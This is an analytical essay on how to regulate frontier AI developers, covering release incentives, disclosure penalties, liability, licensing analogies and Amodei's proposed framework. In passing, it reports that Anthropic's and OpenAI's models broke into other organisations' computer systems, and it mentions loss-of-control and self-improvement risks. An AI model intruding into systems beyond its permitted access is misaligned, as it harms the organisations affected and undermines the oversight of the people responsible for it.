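Supporters of ability triggers can argue that the figure of 5 is far too low for frontier developers, because these developers need tests to find out whether training has worked and want to avoid a public disaster. OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating, even though this greatly hurt the company, is encouraging. But a developer might search less hard for dangerous abilities if a government decided what happened when it found them.

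### Keeping models inside

If duties begin at release, a developer can avoid them by not releasing. Suppose that a model is worth 100 to a developer that releases it and also uses it internally, and 80 to one that only uses it internally. If release brings duties that cost 30, the developer gets 70 by releasing the model and 80 by keeping it. It will keep the model whenever

$$D > R - I$$

where $D$ is the cost of the duties, $R$ is the value with release and $I$ is the value of internal use alone. Here any duties that cost more than 20 are enough. If AI becomes so useful for research that internal use alone is worth 95, duties that cost 6 will be enough.

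Applying the same duties to internal use restores the developer's incentive to release, since it would then get 70 from release and 50 from internal use. Current laws only partly do this, because most of their duties on internal models are vague or hard to enforce.

In 2026, there was a clear gap between developers' internal use of models and their public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of the same class. OpenAI's Erdős disproof and Anthropic's lattice papers also came from unreleased models. But none of these cases shows a company avoiding legal duties, and some delay is normal while a company tests a product.

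Meta's behaviour in Europe is better evidence that legal duties can affect a release. In 2024 the company said it would not offer a new model that handles images in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its terms for Llama 4, in April 2025, again withheld the rights to such models from people and companies based in the EU. Meta's main complaint was about data protection, and it still released the models elsewhere. The case suggests that a developer may give up one market to avoid its rules, which is a much smaller loss than giving up every customer.

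Developers are under strong commercial pressure to release their models. Chips and staff cost billions of dollars, and most developers need revenue from customers to pay for them. A model also loses value quickly, because others may be giving away something similar within months. Safe Superintelligence can wait longer to release because investors cover its expenses, but few companies are in that position.

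For most developers, a delay or a partial release is therefore more likely than permanent secrecy. Anthropic, for example, could charge the public for most of Fable 5's abilities while keeping the most dangerous ones for selected customers. Rules that apply at release can work tolerably well if they cost the developer less than it would lose by delaying release. Publishing a safety report surely costs less than that, but a licence that takes six months might not.

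### Managing appearances

Rules based on intent rely heavily on what a company has promised and recorded, so a company can protect itself by promising little. Suppose one developer publishes 50 specific safety commitments and another publishes 5, and each commitment has an independent 2 percent chance of being broken by accident in a given year. The chances of at least one breach are

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{5} \approx 0.10$$

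The first developer is more than six times as likely to be in trouble, although it may be the safer of the two. A developer can also make its commitments almost impossible to breach by qualifying them with words like "appropriate" and "where feasible".

There are some hints that developers may promise less when the law holds them to their own safety frameworks. Anthropic dropped some of its firmer promises in February 2026, the month after California began requiring large developers to comply with their frameworks. It had loosened parts of its policy before the law existed, so the timing doesn't prove its motive. But the law does give developers a reason to make fewer promises.

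Vague terms also make it easier for developers to delay meeting a commitment. Google had promised to report publicly on the safety of its significant models, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release "experimental". It published a short report about three weeks later.

Companies manage their internal records in the same way. In 2024, the judge in the US government's case against Google over internet search found that Google had trained its staff to avoid words that might interest competition authorities. Google had also let employees' chats disappear after a day unless someone chose to keep them. The government won anyway, mostly with evidence about Google's contracts and its power in the market. The case supports relying on conduct where possible, because a company can hide its reasons for a contract more easily than the contract itself.

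The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiries show how this may work for AI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, published by CBS News in October, reported that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

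The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and the agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. But the agency has much less to check if a developer has said nothing about its safeguards.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that their models broke into other organisations' systems that summer. It is not known whether this drew the FTC's attention, but other developers could reasonably conclude that disclosing such incidents invites investigation. At least two of the organisations Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so the company might well have avoided scrutiny by staying silent.

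A developer in that position will disclose an incident only if

$$P_d < q \times P_c$$

where $P_d$ is the penalty after disclosure, $P_c$ is the penalty if officials discover a concealed incident, and $q$ is the chance that they do. With a penalty of 10 in both cases and a 20 percent chance of discovery, silence costs an expected 2, so the developer will say nothing. A regulator could reduce the penalty after disclosure to below 2, or raise the penalty for concealment above 50.

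In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies low, capped penalties if they searched their files for evidence of risks that they should already have reported. The companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports. Regulators can therefore keep rules about honesty without punishing the most honest companies, as long as they treat voluntary disclosure leniently. However, a company that expects leniency may take less care to prevent incidents.

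### Effects on competition

Many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If an auditor and a safety team cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 20 percent for one that earns $50 million. This is the main reason to exempt small developers, and exemptions do help them to some extent. Garicano and colleagues estimated that, if wages could fall freely, the French duties would raise small firms' profits by about 7 percent, because those firms would pay lower wages and be exempt from the duties. Large firms and workers would lose. The exemption also protected firms that were too inefficient to grow and held back some that could have grown.

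A rule that applies only at release can favour large companies, because they can profit more from a model without releasing it. In the earlier example, a model is worth 100 with release and 80 without. A start-up with no search engine or advertising business to improve might get only 20 from internal use, so it would release the model, pay 30 for the duties and keep 70. Its larger rival would use the model only internally, pay nothing and keep 80. Rules that also cover internal use treat the two more equally, though the start-up will still find the duties harder to afford.

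Intent rules have a similar bias. A large company can hire lawyers to review its safety promises and train its staff in what to write, while the engineers at a start-up will probably put their worries in a chat message. If officials judge both companies by their files, the start-up may look more reckless just because nobody has vetted its records.

A developer can also gain bargaining power from an ability it hasn't released. Anthropic decided which companies could use Mythos Preview to repair their software, and a bank on its list had weeks to fix flaws that a competitor might not have known about. Anthropic had good reasons for its choices, but another developer could demand money or favourable contracts in exchange for the same head start. It could also hint to a government that it would respond to strict rules by withholding a model the government's cyberdefenders wanted.

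The government also has leverage, because an unused capability can attract coercion, as nuclear threshold states have found. Under pressure from the export order of June 2026, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models. A small developer without Anthropic's lawyers and contacts would have had a harder time in the talks, especially since there was no published rule on what the government would accept.

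## Which duties each ground can justify

The more burdensome a rule is, the more justification a government needs to impose it, and the more likely developers are to hide, split or hold back a model. Officials need far more justification to stop a company's training run than to ask for its name and address. Whether capability or intent is the right ground for regulation therefore depends on the duty. The table ranks seven duties by how much they usually burden a developer that would never have caused any harm.

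| Duty | What it means for the developer | What should be enough to impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives officials its name and a contact | The resources to train a frontier model |
| Reporting | Describes its strongest models, including internal ones, and any serious incidents | The resources to train a frontier model |
| Security | Protects its weights from thieves and insiders | A model that would be dangerous in a thief's hands |
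| Outside testing | Lets independent testers use its models without safeguards | A model near the frontier, or signs of a dangerous ability |
| Conditions on release | Limits who can use a model, or for what | Evidence that the safeguards do not contain a dangerous ability |
| A halt | Stops training or using a model | Specific evidence of serious danger that milder measures cannot remove |
| Punishment | Pays fines; in the worst cases, managers go to prison | Proof of a forbidden act and, for severe penalties, of fault |

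Capability alone can justify registration, reporting, security and outside testing, because the reasons for these duties do not depend on the developer's intentions. Thieves can steal a model from a well-meaning company, and the company's staff may not know what the model can do. A good record might justify fewer inspections, but not an exemption. Officials need evidence about a particular model and its safeguards to justify setting conditions on release or ordering a halt. The developer's conduct is often part of that evidence, since a company that has ignored failed tests may well do so again.

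*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends obligations in proportion to the risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which proposes rules for a government-led project, would require developers to report an ability before it reaches the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so that officials have some time to prepare. The ranking in the table is rough, however, because a two-day halt can cost less than a year of outside testing.

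### When the law should step in

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) addresses a more general version of this problem. It sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when the law acts and who enforces it. A state can prevent a dangerous act, for example by refusing to let a nuclear power plant operate. It can penalise the act whether or not anyone gets hurt, such as by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and make whoever caused it pay.

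In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell identifies four factors that help decide between regulating in advance and relying on liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to run.

A state that knows much less than a company about a danger should generally act later, because the harm is evidence of how dangerous the act was. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of guns. A state that cannot tell who will threaten somebody may do better to punish people who brandish guns than to stop everyone from carrying them. This is a good argument for waiting for conduct, and it applies to AI because developers know their models better than officials do. But developers can lack information too, as when Anthropic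 did not know about the open internet connection in its security exercises. A reporting duty also gives the state some of the information it lacks, so the argument is stronger against a halt than against reporting.

Limited ability to pay, however, is a reason to penalize the act rather than wait for harm. In Shavell's example, an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it but has a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 1,000. If the law waits for harm, liability deters only people with assets of at least 500. If the law fines the act itself 100, the fine deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

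Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they could not pay for the harm they cause, and even a rich AI company may be judgment-proof against a catastrophe. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion. If it still had all that money and had a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss would be only $8 million. It would therefore expect to save money by skipping a precaution that cost $20 million a year and removed the risk.

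Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, since insurers would charge careless companies higher annual premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to require the insurance, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure itself against debts it would never pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers would be liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault, but only up to a cap, which makes the risk easier to insure. Insurers would still have to guess at premiums, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to base them on.

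Liability also does little for people who catch an engineered virus and never learn which model, if any, helped its maker.

Waiting until harm occurs is usually cheaper to administer, because most careless acts do no damage. Shavell guesses that if courts had to judge all dangerous behaviour, they would hear at least a thousand times as many cases as they do under ordinary accident law. But there are so few frontier developers that a government could afford to supervise all of them before any harm occurs.

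For catastrophic harm, then, the main reason to wait is that the state knows too little. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that AI's harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers take full account of them, but a regulator will also struggle to prevent harms that nobody can predict. Shavell observes that safety regulators mostly regulate precautions they can judge, such as sprinklers, and not details such as how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. An AI regulator can judge whether a developer guards its weights and isolates its test machines, but probably not how it should mix its training data.

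Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find in a simple model that fining risky acts deters people as well as fining harm does, but punishes more of them. Punishing more people is easier to accept when the penalty is a modest fine than when it is a ban. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that a state should generally use regulation and liability together, so a law that imposes duties on developers should also leave them liable for harm.

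### What a mistake costs

A regulator can compare duties by what they cost and how much risk they remove. If a developer has a yearly chance $p$ of causing harm $H$, a duty that costs $c$ a year and cuts the risk by a share $r$ pays for itself when

$$p \times r \times H > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{r \times H}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 0.1 percent and the harm is $100 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A reporting duty that costs $5 million and cuts the risk by a tenth prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. A halt that costs $5 billion and cuts the risk by nine tenths prevents $90 million, which is less than a fiftieth of its cost. Reporting pays for itself at any chance above 0.05 percent. The halt does so only above

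$$\frac{5}{0.9 \times 100} \approx 0.056$$

or about 5.6 percent.

Officials who start from a 0.1 percent probability of disaster need strong evidence to raise it to 5.6 percent. By Bayes' rule, the evidence must be about 59 times as likely if the developer is heading for disaster as if it is not. The developer's general ability doesn't count as new evidence, because the 0.1 percent estimate already reflects it. A theft of the weights might be strong enough evidence, as might a test in which volunteers easily got past the safeguards and obtained working instructions for a pathogen. Milder measures need less evidence. If a two-week pause to repair a safeguard cost $200 million and halved the risk, it would be worth the cost at any probability of disaster above 0.4 percent.

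But nobody knows the probability of disaster. If experts can defend anything from 0.01 to 10 percent, the same formula can support no duties or a complete halt. The probability also isn't fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. Halting one developer could raise the total risk if more careless rivals took over its customers.

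The formula also ignores what officials could learn before an irreversible harm. Suppose the chance of disaster is either zero or 10 percent, officials think these equally likely, and a pause that costs $500 million would reveal which is right. An immediate $5 billion halt is not worthwhile, because at an average chance of 5 percent it prevents only $4.5 billion of expected harm. But if officials pause first, there is an even chance that they discover a real danger, and halting then prevents $9 billion of expected harm for $5 billion. The expected gain is

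$$0.5 \times (9 - 5) - 0.5 = 1.5$$

or $1.5 billion. If the developer could simply undo the harm, officials would have much less reason to pause.

Adding up costs and benefits in dollars also hides who bears the risk. The developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a launch, but a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model, many of them in countries with no say in the decision. Those people could reasonably refuse to accept the risk even if the launch did more good than harm on average.

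### Restraining people for what they could do

Some people would reject this approach because they think the state should restrain people for what they do, never merely for what they could do. Others worry more about how the state uses its power. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, saw the June order against Anthropic as an arbitrary use of power and urged Congress to legislate. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression.

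Criminal law punishes some people before they have harmed anyone, but seldom just for being able to cause harm. Britain's Explosive Substances Act 1883 makes it a crime to possess explosives in circumstances that suggest an unlawful purpose, unless the person can show a lawful one. The Terrorism Act 2006 criminalises any act in preparation for terrorism, however ordinary, but prosecutors have to prove that the person intended terrorism.

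The Computer Misuse Act 1990, which comes closer to AI, makes it a crime to supply a tool while believing that somebody is likely to use it to break into computers. Read broadly, this might cover every developer that expects a few customers to misuse its model. Official guidance therefore tells prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether the tool is in wide use for legitimate purposes.

Licensing goes further than these offences because it applies to people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. In the United States, anyone who buys explosives generally needs a federal licence or permit. A laboratory that keeps anthrax or certain other dangerous pathogens has to register, follow a security plan, accept inspections and let the FBI check the staff who handle them. It also needs advance approval for some experiments, such as making one of these pathogens resistant to the drugs that treat it.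 Keeping these pathogens without registering can lead to five years in prison.

Both systems control dangerous materials but leave people free to have the skills to work with them. A microbiologist who knows how to grow anthrax doesn't need to register until the laboratory has some. A finished model with dangerous abilities is like the anthrax, so it can justify registration, security and inspection. A team that could train such a model within a year is more like the microbiologist. The state could fairly ask that team to register and report its large training runs, but it has no good case for stopping its work.

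The comparison with anthrax has limits. Anthrax has few uses, while a frontier model does mostly harmless work, so a strict licence to possess such a model would restrict far more innocent activity. American courts might also treat model weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers that question open but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

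The older systems also show that a government can license dangerous things without acting arbitrarily. American officials publish the list of regulated pathogens and review it at least every two years. Officials who refuse an explosives permit must give written reasons, and the applicant can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a court.

### Designs that join the grounds

A law can require developers to disclose information and accept inspections based on how capable their models are, but let officials restrict a model only when there is specific evidence of danger. The capability threshold for disclosure has to change as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It adds that some specialised systems may be dangerous despite scoring poorly on such tests.

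Another way to combine the grounds is to presume that a capable model is dangerous and let the developer prove otherwise. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, worked roughly like this. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, or else take precautions against misuse.

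Presuming that a model has a dangerous ability unless its developer shows otherwise puts the burden of proof on the party with the best information, which fits Shavell's analysis. But tests can hardly prove that an ability is absent, so many honest developers would fail to rebut the presumption. That is acceptable if they then have to guard their model weights. If they had to halt instead, the presumption would amount to a ban on frontier models.

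A presumption can also favour the developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they join a private oversight scheme. Under a weaker alternative, courts would presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call full protection from liability a risky bet while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them. The weaker version is better because a careless developer could still lose in court.

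All of these designs depend on people who look for dangers and report them. Bullock and Arnold recommend protecting employees who disclose risks to public safety, even if the company has not broken the law or its own policies. This matters especially for rules about capability, because an employee who discovers that a model can design a pathogen may not have found a violation. Companies also need lenient treatment when they report their own incidents, or they will have a reason to stay silent.

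Government testers need enough staff to evaluate models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposal, under which a federal testing centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would do little to constrain them.

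### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei made a more forceful proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), published two days before the export order of June 2026. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which have to meet safety standards before they carry passengers. Outside testers would assess models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. If the assessment pointed to unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

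Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released with the essay, covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if the developers either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with no revenue could therefore still be covered because of its spending, whereas it could escape the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties. A small firm that retrained a published model would not be covered, although Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on ability may make sense later.

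Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. It would include any internal models that were substantially riskier than the public ones, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
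- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several optional checks on this power, such as making the agency sue for each remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could issue a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

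One of these optional checks would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would make the government depend heavily on the evaluator. If intelligence agencies knew of a danger that the evaluator had missed, officials would have to find a fault in the evaluation before they could act. A better rule would let officials take their evidence to a judge and get a ruling within days. The listed remedies concern deployment, so they would not clearly allow the agency to stop a training run.

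Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. The exemption for small developers weakens that charge, but a company that had just crossed the threshold would find the duties harder to meet than Anthropic would.

In November, Amodei went further and proposed embedding evaluators in the companies with employee-like access. His essay also proposes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but still calls a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. A speed limit would restrict developers because of what their AI could do, before anything had gone wrong, so its supporters need stronger evidence than for reports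 or evaluations.

### Published standards and judicial review

Developers can follow a standard only if they know what it is. The June order gave Anthropic no description of a safe enough model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders still did not know in October which models the government's voluntary framework covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the attack tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

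Standards should also apply equally to equally capable models, as Anthropic's framework would require of the agency. Under that rule, officials would have had to explain why they restricted Fable 5 when, by Anthropic's account, eight other models could write the same code.

A judge issued a preliminary injunction protecting Anthropic from a set of government sanctions before they took effect. According to the civil liberties group EFF, which filed a brief supporting the injunction, the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted demands to use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans. The label would have effectively stopped agencies and government contractors from doing business with Anthropic. EFF estimates that the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

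Officials might reply that judges know little about pathogens, and that a company could use months of appeals to keep a dangerous model online. A legislature could let an emergency order take effect at once and require a court to review it within, say, two weeks. The judge could appoint independent experts to examine the evidence, in private if necessary. Disputes over registration or a late report can wait for an ordinary appeal.
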